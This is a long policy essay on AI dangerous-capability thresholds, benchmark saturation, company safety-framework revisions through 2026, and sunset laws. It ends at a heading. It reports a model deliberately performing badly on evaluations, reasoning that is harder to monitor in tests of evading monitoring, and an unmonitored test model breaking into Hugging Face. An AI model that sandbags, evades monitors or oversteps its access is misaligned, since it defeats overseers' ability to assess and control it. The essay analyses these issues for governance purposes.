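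Saturated tests can hide real differences between models. Many of the tests first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. Newer tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks.

A saturated test cannot show that a new model is safe, because every new model gets nearly full marks. Full marks do not prove that a model is dangerous either, since competition puzzles are easier than attacks on well-defended networks. A company with only such a test has to apply the safeguard to every new model or find another way to decide which models need it.

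Tests of general ability have become outdated just as quickly. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days to solve. The best model scored about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The index is far from saturated, but a company with a threshold of 30% might have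 had little warning before a model passed it.

### Leaked questions

A model's training data may include a test's questions and answers, and the model can then score well by reproducing memorised answers. In a safety test, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is. This mistake can do harm because it gives a company a reason to dismiss a high score as memorised.

OpenAI was concerned that models might have memorised the answers to ExploitBench, which uses flaws that were already public. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so the drop does not show how much the models had memorised. During the second test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which shows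 that a realistic hacking test can itself produce dangerous information. OpenAI is disclosing both flaws to the software's maintainers.

### Better tools and larger budgets

A model's score also depends on the software around it, called a harness, and on how much computing it may use. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it keep notes, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its earlier reasoning, at a cost of $19,000. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but if a company had set a threshold of 80% on it, Astra would have crossed it only with the second harness.

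Limits on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, can have a similar effect. In November 2025 Epoch AI noticed that models were increasingly running out of tokens on FrontierMath, so it raised the limit tenfold and reran some recent models, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

A model can therefore cross a threshold months after release, without further training, because someone has written a better harness. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported repeating tests at regular intervals (1.41) almost as strongly as testing before release (1.46).

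### Low scores that prove little

A low score is reassuring only if a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task, and only if the evaluators got the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart think a company may be able to justify both assumptions when the danger is a human attacker. Evaluators then need to get at least as much out of the model as an attacker could, and the company can give them an advantage, such as a version without safety training.

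When the danger is a model acting on its own, evaluators have to find the limit of what it can do, but the model might deliberately perform badly. Barnett and Thiergart knew of no way to justify the assumption in that case. Evaluators can look for signs of deliberate failure in a model's written reasoning, but this may be getting harder. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring.

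A low score may also reflect a small budget. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's biology tests, raises this concern about a task of designing RNA sequences. Mythos 5.1 got two hours of tool use and one million tokens, worth about $50. The review estimates that the human participants had two to ten times the resources. Epoch AI allows $300 per problem on its newest mathematics benchmark, so $50 seems low for a test meant to rule out a catastrophic ability.

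### The biology threshold in November 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and Anthropic treats several Claude models as having reached it. CB-2 covers models that could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise needed to design and use a new weapon. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

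The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence, including an exercise in which 32 participants used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria. Of these, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

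Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz writes that such judgments remain "a function of vibes", expects that someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that hold these models back, and doubts that Anthropic's method would detect the resulting step change in advance.

That doubt seems justified. The time saved nearly doubled between the two models, so the case that the model was still below CB-2 rested largely on its poor judgment. A better harness might improve that judgment as suddenly as one improved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Tests with human experts are also slow to repeat. The assessment of Mythos 5.1 agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but noted that the evidence may have come from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic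 had apparently introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026, and it had not disclosed any outside check of the conclusion that the model was below the threshold.

Like Mozilla's old rule on SHA-1, the CB-2 threshold had no measure of when its condition had been met. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* adds that with a single final threshold, every ability a model still lacks counts as evidence that the model is below it. It proposes that companies add lower warning levels and commit in advance to the results that would trigger each one. Companies would still have to use judgment, but they could not choose the triggers after seeing the results.

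### Held-back questions

Evaluators can guard against leaks by keeping questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20, and Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* found no evidence of over-fitting in this result. GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Both groups are small, and one may be harder than the other, so the comparison would miss a modest leak.

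Keeping test problems secret makes scores harder to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that people who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether a higher score reflects deeper reasoning or many unexpectedly easy problems. Mistakes may also last longer when few people can check the questions. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

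Secrecy also makes safety tests harder for outsiders to check. Of the 98 statements in the survey, the one experts agreed with most strongly was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). An independent tester with access to the secret questions could do this, but everyone else would have to trust that tester.

### Carrying a threshold to a new version

Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June 2026, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed 7, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had been impossible to answer correctly as written, a perfect model would have scored only about 60% on the old Tier 4, and no model could have crossed a threshold that a company had set at 70%.

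GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% (17 of 48 problems) on the old Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and about 75% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections could explain most of the difference. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 that were corrected, its score would have risen to 29 of 41, or 71%. Different settings or chance must account for the rest. The rise from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 therefore reflects a better test as well as better models.

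A company can carry a threshold from one version of a test to the next if evaluators run several models on both versions. Suppose the company set a threshold of 40% on version 1. The table uses GPT-5.5's rounded scores and those of two invented models.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (invented) | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 75% |
| Model B (invented) | 45% | 85% |

The old threshold lies halfway between GPT-5.5 and Model B, so the matching point on version 2 is halfway between 75% and 85%, or 80%. If the company kept the threshold at 40%, Model A would need safeguards, although it had scored only half the threshold on version 1. If the company guessed 90% instead, Model B would lose safeguards it already had.

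For the calculation to be reliable, evaluators have to use the same harness and budget for both versions, and the two versions should rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI ran a selection of older models on version 2, and their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. With 41 questions, chance alone typically shifts a score near 80% by about six points. A company that worries more about missing a dangerous model than about a false alarm should therefore choose a figure somewhat below 80%.

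The overlap also has to begin before the old version saturates. Suppose a company had set a threshold of 90% on the original ExploitBench. A straight line between Sol's scores on the two versions and Astra's puts the equivalent threshold at about 23% on the new version. But Astra scored 100% on the original, and a much weaker model might have done so too, so the correct figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 23%. To narrow that range, evaluators would have needed models that scored above Sol's 78.5% but below 100% on the original.

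### Indexes and time horizons

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to many tests at once. It assigns an ability *C* to each model and a difficulty *D* to each test, and chooses the values so that a simple formula fits the known scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* describes how sharply a test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI can add a hard test and drop an easy one without starting a new scale, as long as some models have taken both.

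However, an overall index is a poor guide to a specific danger. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Safety thresholds need a separate index for each danger, like Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, and enough good tests to support each index.

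Index scores can also change after a model's release. By 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter gave Astra a score of 169 instead of 166, perhaps because new results changed the estimates. A company that wrote "168" into its policy would have to specify which edition of the index it meant.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is called the model's time horizon. A model with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working day. The scale has no maximum, and most readers can picture what it means.

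But somebody has to supply ever longer tasks. If METR timed three people on each of 20 month-long tasks, at 160 hours a month and $100 an hour, the timing alone would cost almost $1 million and take at least a month. A long horizon in programming is also weak evidence of a model's skill in biology.

Another approach is to use problems that nobody has solved. In September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. As of late October, every model it had tested had a training cutoff before the first solution was published, so none could have memorised one. Each attempt may cost up to $300, or about $20,000 for a model that tries all 68. Epoch AI lists 17 of the problems as solved, and published solutions can end up in the training data of later models, so the benchmark gradually runs out of usable problems. Safety testers could not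 use this method to test whether a model can design biological weapons, because a successful answer would be a new weapon.

### Declaring a test's assumptions

All these remedies need someone to notice that a test has stopped working. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. For an existing model, the assumptions include that the developer has considered every relevant threat, chosen tasks that the model must be able to do before it can cause the harm, and drawn out the model's full ability.

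Companies also use tests to warn them about future models. They look for an early sign, such as basic programming before sophisticated hacking, and plan to stop when it appears. This works only if the early ability always comes first and the gap is long enough for someone to test the model in between. The jump on the Remote Labor Index shows how short the gap might be.

A declared assumption is most useful if the developer also names the result that would disprove it. The test could then lapse without a committee first agreeing that it was outdated.

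| Assumption | Result that would count against it | Case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The test still separates strong models | Several models score close to the maximum | Two Claude models scored 100% on Cybench |
| The model has not memorised the answers | Scores fall sharply on new questions of similar difficulty | Astra fell from 100% to 39% on newer flaws, though these may have been harder |
| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | A new harness or larger budget raises the score a lot | Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 |
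| The questions and answers are correct | A review finds many errors | Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems |

The assumption that evaluators have considered every threat is harder to handle this way, because nobody can list in advance the results that would reveal a threat they have not thought of.

When a test lapses, the duty attached to it must remain. Barnett and Thiergart would halt development if a company could not justify its assumptions. They say companies cannot currently justify several of the assumptions about models acting on their own. A strict version of the rule would therefore stop work on advanced models immediately. A milder version would treat the threshold as crossed, and require the stronger safeguards, until the company had a working replacement test. Companies would then have a reason to prepare the next test before the old one failed.

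The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted thresholds to be updated frequently (1.47). They also agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21), although those from private companies were less worried about this. But they were evenly split on whether exceeding a risk threshold, defined by the likelihood and severity of harm, should lead to a strict rule such as a ban on release (0.00). Schuett and colleagues attribute the split mainly to unreliable methods of estimating risk. They also acknowledge that the survey never directly asked whether thresholds are a good tool, so it may overstate support for them.

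## Company safety frameworks and their revisions, 2023 to 2026

Most capability thresholds are set in company safety frameworks, which a company can rewrite in weeks. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework in less than three years, and no AI law has changed nearly as often. By comparison, NIST and its predecessor reaffirmed DES three times in 16 years.

METR proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, when METR compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

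### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Early versions defined AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more capable. The reasons in the table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and its public log of updates (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Date | Effect on Anthropic's duties | Reason given |
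|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Mostly loosened, with less frequent testing and no fixed tests, but added a threshold for AI research | "Predefined tests may miss emerging risks" |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a weapons threshold, but dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | The promise "would add unnecessary complexity" |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Loosened protection against theft by employees | The threats "do not warrant protection against either group" of insiders |
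| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unilateral promise to pause, but added public reports | "a collective action problem" |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified | "readers noted two areas" of unclear wording |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Tightened outside review | None |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Redrew the threshold for new weapons | "to better track the threat model of concern" |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrowed the AI-research threshold, but required Anthropic to disclose redactions | The threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" |

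Anthropic corrected some early guesses in its 2024 rewrite. Version 1.0 had required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic later described this as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It concluded that these abilities, at the level it had chosen, did not justify the stronger safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. Version 1.0 had also called for a sixfold safety margin between current models and a dangerous ability. In one area, Anthropic's tests were not explicitly designed to provide that margin, and its methods could not predict it with confidence.

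Anthropic also admitted some small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best out of a model. The new version extended the limit to six months, because the shorter one had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. The tests may well have improved as a result, but doubling a limit after missing it requires a lot of trust from outsiders.

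Version 2.2 came at a more awkward time, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its third safety level. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level had to protect a model against. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards.

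### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI has to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

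The revision loosened some duties and tightened others. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a model's power to change people's beliefs, and left it to usage rules and monitoring. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the case for dropping persuasion unconvincing. The old framework's Critical level had covered a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests, and he argued that a society-wide response to such a model would not excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

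Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". This was partly a change in measurement, because the old framework scored a model with its safeguards in place, by repeating the dangerous-capability tests on the protected version. OpenAI came to regard that method as flawed and now assesses a model's capabilities and the strength of its safeguards separately.

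The new version was stricter in that it covered models that misbehave while OpenAI's own staff are using them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman welcomed this change and thought the new structure more sensible. But the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so Stein-Perlman did not consider it much of a commitment.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, mostly tightening or extending it each time. The first revision added recommended security levels and a procedure for deciding on safeguards before release. The second, version 3.0, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Two leading companies had moved in opposite directions on the same danger, which suggests there was little agreement about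 which thresholds to have.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was based on a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to stop, whatever its competitors were doing.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The recommendations for all developers are more demanding, and Anthropic "cannot commit to following" them alone. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this has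 not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

In exchange, the company took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If that explanation relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The company also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

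Some promises to delay remain, with conditions attached.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
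| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The first two promises apply only once a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation doubles the pace of AI progress. If better hardware and methods together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, doubling the pace would produce two years' gains in one, or an 81-fold gain.

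In July 2026 Anthropic specified that a steady pace of progress does not count as crossing the threshold, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI's help. For example, if AI tools kept the yearly gain at ninefold when it would otherwise have fallen to threefold, that would not be enough to cross it. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, and a steady trend may simply continue. Anthropic had also reworded the threshold in April, so the condition for its remaining promises changed twice within five months of the rewrite.

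In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferring honesty about constraints to a commitment that Anthropic would not keep in practice. GovAI also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

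GovAI's defence is strongest if Anthropic would have broken the promise under pressure. But Anthropic had already warned in earlier versions of its policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so it could have kept the promise until that happened. Instead it gave up the promise in advance, two weeks after writing that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the old AI-research threshold. However, it had already addressed much of what crossing that threshold would have required in a published report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6.

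Certificate authorities had a similar problem with SHA-1 until browser makers imposed the same deadlines on all of them. Anthropic would like outside bodies to decide which developers must justify the safety of their models and whether their arguments are good enough, but nobody can yet do this for every leading developer.

### OpenAI's rival-release clause

OpenAI had dealt with the same worry ten months earlier by writing an exception. It may lower the safeguards it requires against a particular danger if another leading developer creates or releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It then has to meet three conditions:

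1. It judges that lowering the safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition becomes easier to meet as the rival makes more harm possible, because one more dangerous model then adds less harm. The third keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's, but on its own it would let them fall almost to the rival's level. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them, much as a downgrade attack lowers the security of a TLS connection.

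OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, although the public acknowledgement at least lets outsiders dispute its judgment. It may also be able to reach the same result without a public acknowledgement. Its safety advisers already consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require a separate announcement for that.

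Even so, the clause has an advantage over Anthropic's rewrite, which dropped the company's duty because a rival might act. Under the clause, the ordinary duty stays in force until a rival has acted.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI's 2025 framework gives examples of safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. The company expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical for cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security controls.

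During a recent test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had left the model unmonitored because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. New monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. OpenAI also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

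OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI did not invoke the rival-release clause. It released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold evidently mattered, since OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs. But the company had less than four weeks between the first warning and the release to decide what safeguards a Critical model needed and judge whether Astra had them. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls, so whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to "halt further development" depends on when one thinks it had specified the safeguards.

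The framework's coverage had also become outdated. It dealt mainly with the release of models, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before release. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described safeguards for research and internal use.

### Who can change a framework

Companies find it easier to promise to update a policy than to commit to stopping. METR's comparison shows how many of the twelve policies contained each element.

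| Element | Policies that had it in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| How often to test models | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| A commitment to draw out a model's full ability in tests | 7 |

In METR's comparison, the policies of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had no conditions for halting development, and the other eight did. Anthropic's was one of the eight, but Anthropic has since rewritten its policy with much weaker conditions. METR also counts an intention to update as an update policy, which can mean very little. Anthropic and OpenAI have more specific update procedures.

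| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust | An internal safety group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision |
| Regular review | No fixed date for reviewing the policy's content | At least once a year |
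| Public notice | On or before the day the change takes effect | None promised |
| Reasons | A promise to record differences, with reasons given in practice for most changes | A list of changes in the 2025 version, but no promise for later ones |
| Old versions | All on the company's website, many with changes marked | No promise to keep them public |

Anthropic's record is unusually easy to check because anyone can compare the old wording with the new. But Anthropic can publish a weaker rule and start using it the same day. Each year, OpenAI only has to "review and potentially update" its framework. The promised update had still not appeared sixteen months after the 2025 version, when Astra approached the Critical level.

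### What California and the EU require of a revision

SB 53 requires large AI developers to comply with the frameworks they publish and to review them at least once a year. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has similar provisions. Signatories assess their framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. They record how and why they changed it, and give the Commission's AI Office the new text within five business days.

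Neither set of rules requires advance public notice or a regulator's approval. Under SB 53, a company could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model that the old threshold would have stopped, and justify the change to the public four weeks later. NIST, by contrast, usually published drafts of its changes and invited comments.

The Code does push companies to think ahead, because for each danger they have to define at least one level that the model has not reached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it uses to comply with SB 53 and the Code, has three levels for cyberattacks, and the highest is worded almost exactly like the Critical threshold. Once Astra had reached that level, OpenAI needed a fourth. The Code also brought persuasion back, under the name "harmful manipulation", though OpenAI has not yet defined any levels for it.

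These legal documents are separate from the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate document. The legal rules on revisions therefore seem not to cover the documents containing the companies' main promises about pausing. SB 53 may encourage this separation, because a developer must obey whatever it puts in its legal framework and so takes less legal risk by making ambitious promises elsewhere.

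### Corrections and retreats

The best argument for easy revision is that companies wrote the first thresholds before anyone had much experience with dangerous models. Without revisions, Anthropic would have wasted effort by treating self-copying as a trigger for strict safeguards, and OpenAI would have kept judging safeguards by a test it no longer believed in. Anthropic also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance. A five-year review cycle like the one for DES would have left all these mistakes in place.

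A company learns most about a threshold when one of its models gets close to it, which is also when obeying the threshold starts to cost money. Anthropic excluded insider threats from its security standard days before first applying it, and dropped its promise to pause soon after admitting that it was getting hard to show its models were below an important threshold. The company gave a reasonable explanation each time, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a retreat because the company holds most of the evidence about its models and also decides when to change the rule.

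## Review dates, sunset clauses and postponed deadlines, 1976 to 2026

A company that can rewrite its safety framework at any time also chooses when to review it. Lawmakers and standards bodies often try to fix the timing in advance by writing a date into the rule. The date can start a review, end a duty or bring a new one into force. Governments have done this for decades, and many of the dates have not worked as intended.

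### American sunset laws

In the 1930s William O. Douglas, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, suggested abolishing every government agency within ten years of its creation, before the industry it regulated could take it over. President Roosevelt enjoyed the idea but did not act on it. In 1976 Colorado passed the first state sunset law, under which an agency or board closes on a set date unless the legislature votes to keep it. Thirty-six states had sunset laws by 1982, according to *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002), a report for the US Congress. In 1978 the US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill requiring Congress to review most federal programmes at least every ten years, but it never became law.

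The state laws closed many bodies at first. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites two surveys, which found 271 closures by 1982 and 325 by January 1989. That is about 45 a year in the first six years and about 8 a year afterwards, although the surveys may have used different counting methods. The closures did not always shrink government. Florida closed 90 agencies under its law but created 104 new ones.

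Most later reviews ended in renewal. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) collected 505 reviews from 11 states between 2005 and 2014. Legislatures ended 104 of the boards or laws reviewed. Ohio, which reviews many small committees, accounted for 79. In the other ten states, about one review in nine led to closure.

Some states soon stopped using their sunset laws. South Dakota adopted its law in 1977 and suspended it in 1979, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*. By 1990, 12 of the 36 states with such laws had stopped. McMurtry reports reasons including the money and time required, heavy lobbying by affected groups, fewer closures than expected and little public participation. South Carolina followed in 1998 after finding that its reviews cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset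 Commissions* (2006).

Nearly all the states that had abandoned sunset reviews by 1990 had part-time legislators with few expert staff, who struggled to complete the reviews. Such legislatures had also been the most eager to adopt sunset laws, because they hoped to gain more control over state agencies. A regulator with little AI expertise could make the same mistake if it relies on automatic dates to make up for that lack, because the reviews still require expertise.

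Texas has kept its sunset reviews going through a permanent commission with its own staff. The commission reviewed 13 bodies in 2024 and 2025, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations. Baugus and Bose argue that sunset laws mainly give legislators bargaining power, because an agency that needs their votes to survive has to listen to them. The threat of abolition has to be believable, and Texas once let its dental licensing board lapse after the board failed to reach a compromise that legislators wanted.

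The threat of expiry has little effect if renewal is routine. Idaho's administrative rules expire every year, but a study quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, found that they were "more or less automatically extended". The Council of State Governments lists a scheme in which an agency can keep a regulation in force by filing a letter at least once every seven years.

The economic evidence for sunset laws is weak. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* links adopting a sunset law to a 27% rise in output per person within ten years. That is hard to believe, since the laws mostly led to reviews of licensing boards, and the estimate falls considerably when the researchers leave out states without a good match for comparison. Their finding that the gains fade after about five years is more plausible, because it fits the early burst of closures. An earlier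 study cited by Baugus and Bose found no significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws.

These laws mostly dealt with agencies and boards, so they are better evidence about whether people carry out reviews than about what happens when a safety requirement expires.

### Surveillance powers and air pollution

Congress has used sunset clauses less often, but it put one in the Patriot Act, which it passed soon after the attacks of September 2001. Sixteen of the Act's surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. It extended those two powers once in 2010 and twice in 2011 without changing them.

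In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using one of the remaining powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Earlier renewals had changed little because most people, including many legislators, did not know how the government was using the powers. Once they knew, the expiry date gave critics a chance to demand changes. The powers lapsed briefly in June 2015, and Congress then restored them but ended the bulk collection. They lapsed again in March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal.

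The Clean Air Act has a review clause instead. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits for common air pollutants every five years, and the old limit stays in force until the agency changes it. The EPA has often been late. It set a limit for lead in 1978 and first changed it in 2008, making it ten times stricter. It acted then because an environmental group had sued and a court had set a deadline. The Act lets members of the public sue over a missed review, so courts can enforce the review dates.

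### Periodic reviews of technical standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews each of its standards at least every five years. According to the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, the responsible committee can start a review earlier, but if it does nothing, a ballot begins automatically after five years. ISO asks its national members whether they use the standard, whether their country has adopted it or refers to it in regulations, and whether it is still technically sound.

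An automatic ballot prevents a committee from forgetting a standard, but members can still vote to keep an outdated one, much as NIST and its predecessor reaffirmed DES. A five-year review cycle is also long for AI. Tier 4 of FrontierMath became saturated in 14 months, so a standard that relied on such a test could be useless for most of the cycle unless the committee started its review early.

The IETF's rule was stricter on paper. It required a review of any standard that had spent two years below the top maturity level, and another review every year after that. TLS 1.0, published in January 1999, should therefore have had six reviews before its successor appeared in April 2006. According to the news site BTW Media, the IETF had not been carrying out the required reviews. *Standards Track Maturity Levels* (Housley, 2011; RFC 6410) abolished the requirement and set no new review cycle for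 standards at any level.

Dropping the rule did little harm in practice and at least made the written procedure match what the IETF actually did. It also meant that an old protocol would get attention only when somebody chose to write a document about it, as happened with SSL 3.0 after the POODLE attack. The IETF's annual reviews probably failed because busy volunteers had to start each one, whereas ISO ballots start automatically.

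### The European Union postpones its high-risk rules

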